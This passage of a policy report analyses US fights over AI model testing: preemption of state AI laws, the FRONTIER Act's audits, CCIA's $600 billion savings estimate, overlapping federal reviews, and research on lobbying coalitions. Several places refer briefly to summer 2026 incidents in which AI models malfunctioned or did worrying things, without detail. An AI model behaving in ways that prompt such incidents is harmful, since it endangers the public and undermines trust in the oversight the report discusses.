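| AI company executives and staff | Mainly Anthropic and OpenAI; employees made a separate request | Outside evaluators, or CAISI in OpenAI's plan | Yes, in the companies' later proposals | Anthropic: a court or agency could block the model | Anthropic: above 10^25 operations, plus high revenue or spending | Anthropic: a ceiling in October, mostly a floor in November |

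Companies joined in large numbers only when testing was voluntary. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft combined compulsory checks with limits on state law, while the conservative and advocacy campaigns did not offer that trade. Industry therefore appears to want preemption of state law in return for accepting compulsory checks.

Critics of new rules often complain of a "patchwork" or a burden on innovation, which can mean three different things:

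- the cost of compliance, which a company bears even if only one government regulates it
- conflict between state and federal rules
- duplication, when several federal agencies examine the same model

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others, or may make them worse.

### The cost of compliance

Voluntary testing is the simplest way to limit cost, because a company can decline a test it finds too expensive. Compulsory schemes mostly rely on size thresholds to limit it. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, argues that tying duties to AI spending lets smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

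The thresholds exempt small companies from audits, but not from every duty. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted a revenue minimum in the June draft, but the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives drops it. Even a small developer of frontier models would therefore have to publish reports on them and report serious incidents. When a developer modifies an existing model, the bill also counts the computing power used in the original training run. A startup that fine-tuned a large downloaded model might therefore have to file reports or risk penalties of up to $1 million a day. The startup could argue that another company had trained the model, but a revenue minimum would make its exemption clear.

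Information protections reduce the risk that a test will expose a company's secrets. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict its compliance auditor's note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the premises. The administration also promises to safeguard confidentiality and intellectual property in its voluntary review, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* (2026). These precautions are reasonable for model weights, but they may slow the auditor's work on ordinary records, and the developer usually pays for the auditor's time.

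Deadlines limit how long a review can delay a release, but not how much staff time the review takes. Expiry dates limit how long a badly designed rule can last, but they do little for a company that has already hired a compliance team, and they make it harder to plan.

Most estimates of the cost of regulation concern other kinds of law. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its AI Act. That law dealt with discrimination by AI systems, an issue that affects many ordinary businesses, whereas frontier audits would apply to a handful of developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May 2026, before it was due to take effect.

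### State rules that differ and state rules that conflict

Most differences between the state laws on frontier models are not conflicts, because a company can still obey all of the laws. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A developer that reports to all three states within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. It has to file three reports, but their contents will largely overlap.

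At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers gave an example closer to a real conflict. He heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, among others, according to CFO Dive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he pointed to laws that require online services to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do so. The FRONTIER Act would not resolve this, because it explicitly leaves state laws on age verification in place.

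Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued on the same panel that a strong federal law would not need a preemption clause. Under ordinary legal principles, federal law already prevails when it directly contradicts state law. Companies would still have to comply with rules that differ without contradicting each other.

The industry's argument about overlapping rules is stronger for future laws than for current ones. Virginia is studying a system of licensed auditors, and Utah may reconsider a frontier AI bill in 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November. A company with billions in revenue can manage three similar laws, but a dozen different audits would be a serious expense.

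### The January 2026 letters

On 28 January 2026, 43 organizations asked Congress to temporarily preempt "certain state laws" on AI. Most were free-market think tanks and advocacy groups, including Americans for Tax Reform and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Two technology trade associations, CCIA and NetChoice, also signed. Eleven signatories that work mainly on policy in a single state or region were asking Congress to limit the state governments they usually try to influence.

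Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) makes three main arguments: a few large states could end up setting rules for the whole country, the cost of complying with different rules would raise prices for consumers, and startups would suffer most because they can't absorb legal costs as large companies can. The signatories wanted existing laws and federal agencies to keep operating while Congress wrote a national framework.

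The letter's signatories did not name the laws they wanted to suspend or say how long the suspension should last. They also took no position on federal testing, so the Consumer Technology Association could sign this letter after signing the October 2024 letter in favour of the AI Safety Institute.

The argument about startups is more persuasive when applied to broad laws like Colorado's than to frontier audits, because the state frontier laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. The argument about large states applies more widely. A developer can hardly withdraw from California, so a rule there affects what people in Texas can use. But federal standards would solve that problem better than a period without state standards.

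The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, another free-market group, had made this objection two weeks earlier in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), Ryan Nabil's letter to the House subcommittee that Obernolte chairs. Nabil agreed that fragmented state laws were a problem. He thought Congress could pass federal standards and preemption together, but should not override state rules before it had something to replace them with. He also wanted states to keep regulating AI in employment, housing and health care.

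The two letters would put Congress in different bargaining positions. If Congress preempts state laws first, developers get relief immediately and have less reason to support compulsory testing. An expiry date on preemption restores some of that incentive, but only as the date approaches. If Congress passes preemption and testing together, it can offer relief in exchange for duties, as Obernolte and Trahan tried to do.

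### The $600 billion estimate

The 28 January letter contains no estimate of savings, but CCIA, one of its signatories, had published an estimate two months earlier. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. About $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from higher tax revenue.

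For the contracts, Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He takes from CCIA's own research a finding that AI makes workers 15% more productive, and supposes that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20%:

15% × 20% = 3%

3% × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

He gives no source for the 20%. The calculation also works only if another 20% of the whole workforce adopts AI. If half of workers already used it and their number rose by a fifth, the new users would be 10% of the workforce, and the savings would be $19.5 billion. For the full savings, contractors would also have to pass on the entire gain through lower prices.

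The tax estimate is much larger and rests on a weaker assumption. Wagener starts with a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. He has the yearly gain grow from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, for a total of about $3.2 trillion. The government usually collects 17.3% of output in revenue:

17.3% × $3.2 trillion ≈ $561 billion

Penn Wharton forecast the economic effect of AI, but Wagener's table attributes the whole gain to preempting state laws, as if AI would add nothing to the economy without preemption. He argues that fragmented rules would greatly slow adoption, but slower adoption would still produce some of the gain. If state laws would prevent a tenth of the gain, preemption would bring in about $56 billion in tax revenue. The tenth is hypothetical, and Wagener has not shown that the actual share is 100%.

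His earlier work shows how sensitive the total is to its assumptions. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), which he published in May, put the benefit at up to $269 billion. It assumed a 25% gain in productivity, which would save $65 billion on contracts, and a steady $120 billion a year in additional output, which would raise $204 billion in tax revenue. His estimate six months later cut the contract savings by 40% and nearly tripled the tax revenue.

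Even a sound version of the estimate would not apply to the FRONTIER Act. Wagener considered all state laws that single out AI, and he counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of them in force.

### Replies from states and consumer groups

Three days before CCIA published its estimate, 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. According to their national association (NAAG, 2025), they argued that states had already responded to scams and deepfakes, and wanted the federal government to work with the states instead.

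In a letter on 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states made a more specific objection to the June draft's three-year bar. They warned that technology companies "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A letter to Congress published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads argues that preemption can work even if companies lose in court, because a state may abandon a law if it becomes too expensive to defend.

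This worry is justified when the wording is vague. Bullock could not find the June draft's phrase "specifically regulating" in any existing preemption statute. No court had interpreted it, so a company could have challenged almost any law that affected how developers build models. A precise list of barred rules, as in the July bill, gives companies fewer grounds for such suits.

The groups behind the Check My Ads letter called the draft's federal rules on audits and enforcement legitimate proposals, but saw no reason to tie them to preemption of state law. On policy grounds they are right, since Congress can require audits without preempting state law. The reason to combine audits with preemption is political, and the groups did not explain how a bill without preemption would win enough Republican votes.

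Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who signed the June letter, said at the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July bill divides responsibilities in a similar way. Yet Fiefia's own bill would require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to Utah, a requirement the July bill would forbid. His bill is consistent with his panel remarks if he wants states to act until Congress does. He also dislikes long freezes on state law, and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

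A federal floor would satisfy many of these critics but raises the question of who decides whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. If federal law required an audit by a licensed auditor every six months, and a state required one by any competent firm every three months, the state's audits would be more frequent but might be worse. Bullock makes a similar criticism of the Illinois law, which relies on general auditing standards and gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same wording for its yearly compliance audit, so federal law could have the same weakness.

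### Duplication among federal agencies

Overriding state law would not reduce the number of federal agencies that want to examine a model. CAISI already conducts voluntary tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The voluntary review under the June executive order also covers cyber capabilities, and A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists NIST only as one of the agencies that must be consulted on the review's design. If a company takes part in both schemes, the government could test its model's hacking skills twice.

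The bills requiring government testing would add an Energy Department evaluation and a second NSA review. Under the June draft, NIST and the Energy Department would also have to set up centres for testing AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These schemes define the models they cover by computing power, cyber capability or rules an agency has yet to write, so a company might have to check a new model against several definitions.

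Reporting could become just as complicated. A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would have NIST, in consultation with CISA, run a voluntary programme and a national database for AI flaws. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious incidents to a new Commerce official, and the White House has a programme for software vulnerabilities called Gold Eagle. If thieves used a software flaw to copy a model's weights, the developer might report the same event to all three.

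The FRONTIER Act also has overlapping requirements. The yearly audit covers whether the largest developers followed their safety frameworks, and their licensed auditors would have to make a finding on the same question at least every six months. The bill does not appear to stop one firm from doing both jobs. Using one firm would save some effort, but there would be no second opinion.

Some overlap is useful because the Energy Department knows more about nuclear weapons than CAISI does, and the NSA knows more about cyberattacks. A second test can also catch a mistake in the first. Overlap is wasteful when every agency makes a developer prepare the same records and build a new secure connection.

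Rules that protect companies' information can make duplication between agencies worse. The Senate text of Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's bill has a section on agency coordination, but its confidentiality rule could force the NSA to ask a developer for documents that CAISI already has. Obernolte's bill on CAISI has no such rule, so it handles duplication better.

In his January letter, Nabil supported more federal evaluation but thought it was spreading across NIST, CAISI, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation faster than the rules for it. He wanted Congress to separate research and assessment from enforcement, so that a scientific test would not turn into a regulatory one without warning. This would reassure companies that volunteer for testing. But if the separation were too strict, a tester who found an urgent danger might have no way to get anyone to act on it.

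The FRONTIER Act would let only the Commerce Secretary restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but any number of agencies could still duplicate each other's tests. The Secretary's exclusive power could conflict with Gottheimer and Lawler's NSA bill. If Congress passed both as written and the NSA told a developer to fix an imminent bioweapons risk before release, the developer could argue that only the Commerce Secretary had that power. The NSA might then have more authority over distant risks than imminent ones. Congress could prevent this by having the NSA bill refer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers.

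### One model and three examinations

Suppose a large developer is about to release a new model. A state and the federal government each require a separate yearly audit, and the NSA must review the model before release. Both auditors check whether the developer followed its safety framework, and each check takes 70 days of the developer's staff time. The state auditor also checks whether the developer can shut the model down within an hour, which takes 10 days. The federal auditor also checks whether the safeguards are adequate, which takes 50 days. The NSA's weapons and cyber tests take 60 days of staff time, plus 20 days to assemble records that the federal auditor already has.

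These figures are invented, but they illustrate where work is repeated. Mutual recognition means each authority accepts the others' work on shared questions.

| | State audit | Federal audit | NSA review | Total staff-days | Repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, if the state's stricter audit survives | 80 | 120 | 80 | 280 | 90 |
| Ceiling | 0 | 120 | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| Recognition between the state and the federal auditor | 10 | 120 | 80 | 210 | 20 |
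| Recognition among all three | 10 | 120 | 60 | 190 | 0 |

The ceiling saves 80 days, 10 of them by dropping the question about shutting the model down. Recognition between the state and the federal auditor saves the other 70 days without dropping the question. The last 20 days of repeated work come from an overlap between two federal requirements, so only an agreement that includes the NSA removes them.

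None of these arrangements would bring the release forward unless it also shortened the NSA's review, which could take 30 to 60 calendar days. The state audits are yearly and do not delay any particular model. A company that mainly wants speed should therefore care more about the NSA's deadline than about state audits.

The number of states matters more for the time spent on audits. If five states each required an 80-day audit, the company would spend 600 days in total under the floor. It would still spend 200 under a ceiling, and 250 under recognition between the states and the federal auditor if each state asked one extra question. This is the strongest argument against a simple floor, but it supports recognition almost as well as it supports a ceiling.

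A state that recognized federal audits would have to trust the federal auditor, and a lenient auditor's mistakes would affect every state that accepted its audits. The NSA could use the auditor's records, but it could not show a state its classified results. Obernolte's ban on using company information for regulation might also prevent a state from relying on a CAISI test, even if the developer wanted the state to use it.

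Congress could still encourage states to accept federal findings without abolishing state audits. Hung (2026) discusses conditional preemption and waivers as ways to balance federal and state power over AI. Here, conditional preemption could mean that Congress overrides a state's audit only if the state refuses to accept federal findings on questions both audits cover. The FRONTIER Act already contains one piece of such a system, since state attorneys general could opt in to receive the licensed auditors' reports. Their states would then need to ask only about what the reports left out.

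## How the coalitions' influence has been assessed

A coalition can influence what Congress considers, what a bill says, or what becomes law. For example, it might persuade a committee chair by letter to schedule a markup, or its criticism might lead sponsors to narrow a clause. No campaign has yet won a law that gives the federal testing office a statutory basis or makes developers submit to tests, so most evidence of influence concerns Congress's agenda and the text of bills.

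There is little evidence that the coalitions had influence in most of the seven campaigns. The strongest evidence is the rewriting of the clause on state laws in the June 2026 draft, but Democratic members of Congress had also rejected the original clause.

### Why a bill's success proves little

Groups tend to support bills that are likely to advance anyway. Suppose Congress has 50 popular bills and 50 controversial ones, and it passes 40% of the popular bills and 5% of the controversial ones whatever outside groups do. If groups endorse 40 of the popular bills and 10 of the controversial ones, 33% of the endorsed bills pass, compared with 12% of the rest. The endorsed bills pass at almost three times the rate of the others, even though the endorsements had no effect.

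Sponsors also seek endorsements. *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) describes how House offices send a group the text of a bill before introducing it, wait for the group to review it, and make any changes it wants. Comparing only the published versions would not reveal that influence. Sometimes a group writes the bill itself and finds a sponsor, but a member of Congress who sees only the list of endorsers cannot tell whether a group wrote the bill or only endorsed it.

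An event can also influence a coalition and Congress separately. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 strengthened advocacy groups' demands for compulsory testing and alarmed lawmakers. If a senator then proposed what the groups wanted, the senator may have been responding to the break-in rather than to the groups. A group's failure to pass its own bill doesn't prove it lacked influence either, since it may still have stopped a bill it disliked.

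Jay Obernolte's 2024 and 2026 bills to put the testing office into law both passed committee easily, although the 2026 bill had far fewer endorsers. This is only a rough guide to the coalitions' influence, because the office's troubles in 2026 gave members new reasons to act.

### Research on lobbying coalitions

#### Who supports a bill

Most bills die in committee. The political scientist Geoff Lorenz studied which ones survive, using public positions that interest groups took on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. He writes in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters represented many industries and causes. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal. Donations from supporters' political action committees made almost no difference.

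Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs have little time and want to spend it on bills that can survive later votes. Support from a varied coalition suggests that a bill can survive them, and the coalition's members have connections to legislators from many districts. He gives the example of the Republican tax cuts of 2017. More organizations opposed the cuts than supported them, but the supporters came from a wider range of interests, and the cuts passed.

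The link between diversity and committee attention was stronger when different parties controlled the White House and at least one chamber of Congress, as they will from January 2027.

The study shows an association, but it cannot rule out that diverse groups gather around bills with good prospects. It also leaves out private lobbying and changes to a bill's text. Its data on bill positions came from MapLight, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020) caution in *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org* that MapLight's research methods affect which bills and positions the data cover.

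The 2024 campaign for the AI Safety Institute fits Lorenz's pattern. Chipmakers, universities, consumer advocates and AI safety groups supported authorization, and committees in both chambers approved bills. But the letters themselves are very unlikely to have put the bills on the agenda, because the first was sent two days before the Senate markup, which the committee had presumably already scheduled, and the second came after both committees had voted.

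The number of groups endorsing a bill seems to matter more once the bill reaches the House floor. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues examined 6,633 bills that House members had promoted to one another in "Dear Colleague" letters between 1999 and 2010, and recorded which interest groups the letters named as supporters. They estimated that a bill had a 9% chance of passing the House with no endorsements, 10% with ten, and 20% with 75.

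Before that stage, a typical bill without a well-connected endorser was predicted to attract 33 cosponsors, and an endorsement from one of the best-connected groups raised the prediction to 51. Matching that would take 61 endorsements from groups with average connections. Neither the number of groups nor their connections directly predicted whether a committee would approve a bill, although bills with more cosponsors did slightly better. This does not necessarily contradict Lorenz, because Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues did not measure how varied the supporters were.

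Researchers have counted groups as connected if they signed the same briefs to the Supreme Court, a measure that suits AI policy poorly. By this measure, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the most powerful lobbies in Washington, scored close to the minimum. An AI developer that rarely signs such briefs would also look unimportant, whatever senators thought of it.

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that combined different kinds of interests were more likely than coalitions of similar groups to get the policy they wanted on issues that attracted many advocates, but less likely on issues that attracted few. Junk argues that policymakers care more about broad support when an issue is prominent, and that outside pressure gives partners with different interests a reason to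 overcome their differences.

If the same is true in the United States, the AI coalitions were diverse at the wrong time. Companies and safety groups signed together in 2024, when few people outside the field had heard of the institute. By September 2026 AI safety was a prominent issue, but the companies had left the coalition. Junk's results may not apply there, since most of the countries she studied have parliamentary governments that can usually pass their own bills. She also measured whether a coalition got what it wanted, not whether it caused the result.

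The September coalition was still politically diverse. In the podcast interview *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, Grossmann and the political scientist Jesse Crosson discuss how American interest groups increasingly build coalitions within one party, historically a less effective way to change policy. The September letter went against that trend by bringing the conservative Institute for Family Studies together with Public Citizen.

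How far a bill advances may depend more on its content than on who supports it. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz estimated the ideological position of 1,007 bills and found that moderate proposals advanced further than partisan ones. The bills to put CAISI into law provided for voluntary testing by an existing office. Their moderation could explain both why so many groups supported them and why committees approved them.

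#### Money and the status quo

In the broadest study of lobbying in Washington, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues and found that 60% of recent campaigns had failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

To avoid the usual bias towards well-known issues, the researchers sampled lobbying reports, giving more weight to active organizations, and asked a lobbyist at each selected organization to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. Between 1999 and 2002, they interviewed more than 300 people, including some on each side of the issues. They identified 2,221 major participants and checked the outcomes over four years.

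The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of the issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. Baumgartner and colleagues offer two main reasons why money made so little difference. A strong campaign provokes its opponents to organize, and rich groups often work alongside poor ones, so both get the same result. Having allies in government, such as committee chairs, was more consistently linked to success, though still weakly.

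One of their cases resembles the 2024 campaign for the AI Safety Institute. Nearly 100 business and consumer groups wanted to abolish a 3% federal tax on telephone bills. They had money and well-connected lobbyists, and nobody organized against them. In May 2000 the House passed their bill with only two votes against, but the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time. By the next Congress the budget surplus had disappeared, and the bill died. The AI institute's supporters also faced active opposition from Ted Cruz.

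The book acknowledges an important limit to the finding about money. Existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, and some issues never reach the agenda. A company content with voluntary testing needs only for Congress to do nothing, as it usually does. Researchers who compare spending with policy change could easily miss that advantage.

### Studies of AI lobbying and capture

Researchers have mostly studied how AI companies might gain influence through lobbying, and much less often whether they changed a particular bill. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024. They defined regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so lobbying for a law that serves the public interest does not count as capture.

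Most of the experts interviewed did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none, whereas Cruz and David Sacks accuse companies of seeking rules that keep out competitors. Only three interviews dealt with companies using regulation against competitors. One economist thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run cost billions of dollars. That may be true of a small startup, but an audit rule might still hurt a mid-sized developer that can already afford such a run.

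The experts' most common concern was agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company can shape a later law by publishing its own safety policy first, and one expert said such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The FRONTIER Act is consistent with this concern, because it would have auditors check whether developers follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Lawmakers could have chosen that design because company practices already existed, or because nobody had agreed on better standards.

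Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. If so, a signature on a coalition letter could overstate a company's support. The study's sample was small and included nobody then working at a company that develops general-purpose models, and the interviews took place before any of the seven campaigns. The interviews show which channels well-informed observers considered important, but cannot measure how much any channel changed policy.

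*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used documents instead of interviews, analysing 2,664 public comments about AI that companies, universities, governments and others had sent to federal agencies. Language models extracted the sources cited in each comment and helped classify them. The study found little support for the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information, because comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited considerably more research and legal sources.

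This result does not show that companies lacked influence. An official might give more weight to one uncited paragraph from OpenAI than to a professor's 50 references. The researchers also excluded comments shorter than two pages and looked only at cases where the agency had published a response. Most importantly, they studied federal agencies, which must consider public comments before issuing a rule, while Congress has no such duty when it receives a letter. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture.

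Other researchers are more critical of the industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane and six co-authors, 2026) maps what its subtitle calls "industry interference and government complicity". According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers found former policymakers taking jobs with AI companies, large political donations, and officials who owned shares in companies they regulated. They recommend binding rules for contacts between government and industry. These examples are good evidence of conflicts of interest, but showing that a conflict changed a testing bill would also require tracing it to a decision about that bill.

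*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) takes a less direct approach, examining six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024 for common assumptions about technology and the public interest that favour industry. This method could detect influence that never appears as a request, but it depends heavily on one reader's interpretation of the testimony. A senator may also share an assumption with a company without having learned it from the company.

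R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that advocacy groups with sincere moral aims can unintentionally help industry by persuading lawmakers to focus on possible harms, which gives company lobbyists an opportunity to shape the resulting rules in their favor. It calls such groups "Baptists", after an old theory that Baptists and illegal liquor sellers both benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The 2024 coalition had a similar mix of motives, but its bills would have placed no requirements on small competitors. The theory applies better to compulsory audits, which companies and safety groups both came to support in 2026.

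### Lobbying, election and funding figures

Industry has far more lobbyists than its critics do. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose 120% from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85% of those working in 2023. Those figures predate all seven campaigns and cover every AI issue, including copyright and military contracts as well as model testing.

Official disclosures have similar gaps. Organizations report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills and issues they worked on, but they need not say how much they spent on each. Baumgartner and colleagues note that the legal definition of lobbying excludes testimony at public hearings and campaigns that urge citizens to contact Congress. A church-based campaign like Humans First could therefore spend heavily on mobilizing voters and report little of it.

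A lobbying total does not show what a company asked for. Anthropic's representatives could spend as much promoting compulsory audits as they spent trying to limit the Commerce Department's power to block models. Labeling the whole sum as spending "for" or "against" regulation would be misleading.

The influence of campaign money is hard to assess for a different reason, which is that donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them. But the threat of spending can still influence officials. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If an official avoided the subject as a result, the firm would have influenced that official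 before spending any money.

The older studies are a poor guide to this kind of spending. Lorenz measured PAC contributions, and Baumgartner's team collected its data years before court decisions in 2010 allowed outside groups to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Independent advertising can change who sits in Congress as well as how members vote, and comparing bills within one Congress would not detect a change in membership. But a candidate's victory would not show that AI money had decided the race, particularly in a year like 2026, when Democrats gained seats across the country.

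Some organizations that seem independent of one another have also received money from the same funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported METR and the project behind Humans First. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which has reported extensively on CAISI. Transformer disclosed the funding in an article that argued for a stronger CAISI, when it mentioned one of Coefficient Giving's managing directors.

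Humans First and METR both defend their independence. Transformer relies on disclosing its connection, which lets readers judge for themselves but does not remove it.

Shared funding matters most when a coalition's support is measured by counting signatures. If one philanthropy supports five signatories, a senator may see five separate interests when they are partly the same one. Shared funding is weaker evidence that the signatories are insincere, because funders often choose groups that already agree with them. Telecommunications companies paid for the entire campaign against the telephone tax, but the consumer groups that joined them believed the tax hurt their members.

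### Influence in the seven campaigns

The table gives a judgement of each campaign's influence on the agenda and the text of bills, and the strongest alternative explanation for what happened.

| Campaign | What Congress considered | What bills said | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 letters to authorize the AI Safety Institute | Little sign | Little sign | The sponsors' own views |
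| Funding letters, 2024–2026 | Little sign | Little sign | Priorities of appropriators and the White House |
| 2026 bills to put CAISI into law | Little sign | Little sign | Obernolte's own views and the White House's treatment of CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | Little sign | Probably substantial | Democratic members' opposition to the draft |
| Government testing before release | Little sign | Little sign | The sponsors' own views, and later the model incidents |
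| September 2026 letter | Perhaps some | Possible, in Maria Cantwell's framework | Model incidents |
| AI company executives and staff | Probably some | Some, mainly through delay | Model incidents and party disagreements |

#### The agenda

Lawmakers had usually taken up an idea before a coalition wrote to them. Cantwell and Todd Young introduced their bill on the AI Safety Institute three months before the first authorization letter. Obernolte was following a recommendation from the House's own AI task force. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing more than seven months before Humans First did. Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern more generally, with government officials making up about 40% of the advocates they identified. A coalition can help such a sponsor find allies, but that is a smaller achievement than persuading Congress to take up the subject.

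By September 2026 too many people were demanding action for any single letter to explain the attention. On the day of the letter to Senate leaders, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, Saxena reported. The summer's incidents explain the attention better because they affected people with no connection to the coalition. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and according to Lau and colleagues, its jobs will include assessing why AI systems malfunction.

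Company leaders probably had some effect of their own. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and other chief executives agreed, it became harder to argue that only outsiders were worried. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, so they could move quickly. That suggests company support made audits look achievable. But the executives were also reacting to what their models had done, so their influence is hard to separate from the incidents' effect.

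#### The text

The FRONTIER Act provides the clearest evidence because the draft and the bill are both public, and critics made a specific complaint between the two. But the sponsors did not need outside groups to know that the draft was in trouble. Transformer reported that the draft's preemption clause was too broad for most Democrats and had "all but killed" its chances in this Congress.

The case that the coalition influenced Cantwell's framework is weaker. She left out its request to let states pass stricter laws, the part that would have distinguished the coalition's influence from a general reaction to the summer's events.

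Anthropic showed a different kind of influence in July, when its disagreements with senators reportedly held up the bill that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. Few advocacy groups could have delayed a majority leader's bill. The dispute does not explain all of the bill's delays, because the talks stalled again in September and senators also disagreed among themselves.

The conservative campaign had little visible effect on the White House, which opposed licensing. That opposition also limited what sympathetic lawmakers could achieve, because President Trump could veto their bills.

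#### The law

Congress has been willing to legislate on AI testing in defence bills. Kraus (2026) describes several examples in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Kraus once worked for the Center for AI Policy, which signed both 2024 letters. The December 2025 defence bill required the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing its major AI systems and intelligence agencies to set testing standards. The December 2024 bill left out the AI Safety Institute but gave the National Security Agency's AI Security Center a statutory basis.

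Lawmakers were also willing to spend money. The 2025 bill authorized $150 million a year for two years to control American investment in sensitive technologies in China and other countries of concern. Kraus calculates that this was about nine times what the Treasury had requested in early 2024 to set up such a programme. CAISI's supporters were asking for much less, so it is unlikely that Congress rejected them because it could not agree on any AI law or afford a small office. Party opposition in the Senate better explains the rejection in 2024, when Axios described the institute's bill as broadly bipartisan and backed by industry.

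The funding letters are the only campaign that coincided with a favourable law, which spared NIST from deep cuts but did not raise CAISI's limit. Members of Congress also had their own projects in NIST's budget to protect.

Groups on the same side of the debate did better when they were trying to stop something. Opponents of limits on state AI laws defeated the proposed moratorium in 2025, and a year later the June draft stalled. These opponents were not necessarily more skilful than the groups asking for new laws, and several groups did both. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of success. A bill must pass every stage to become law, so its opponents need to block it at only one.
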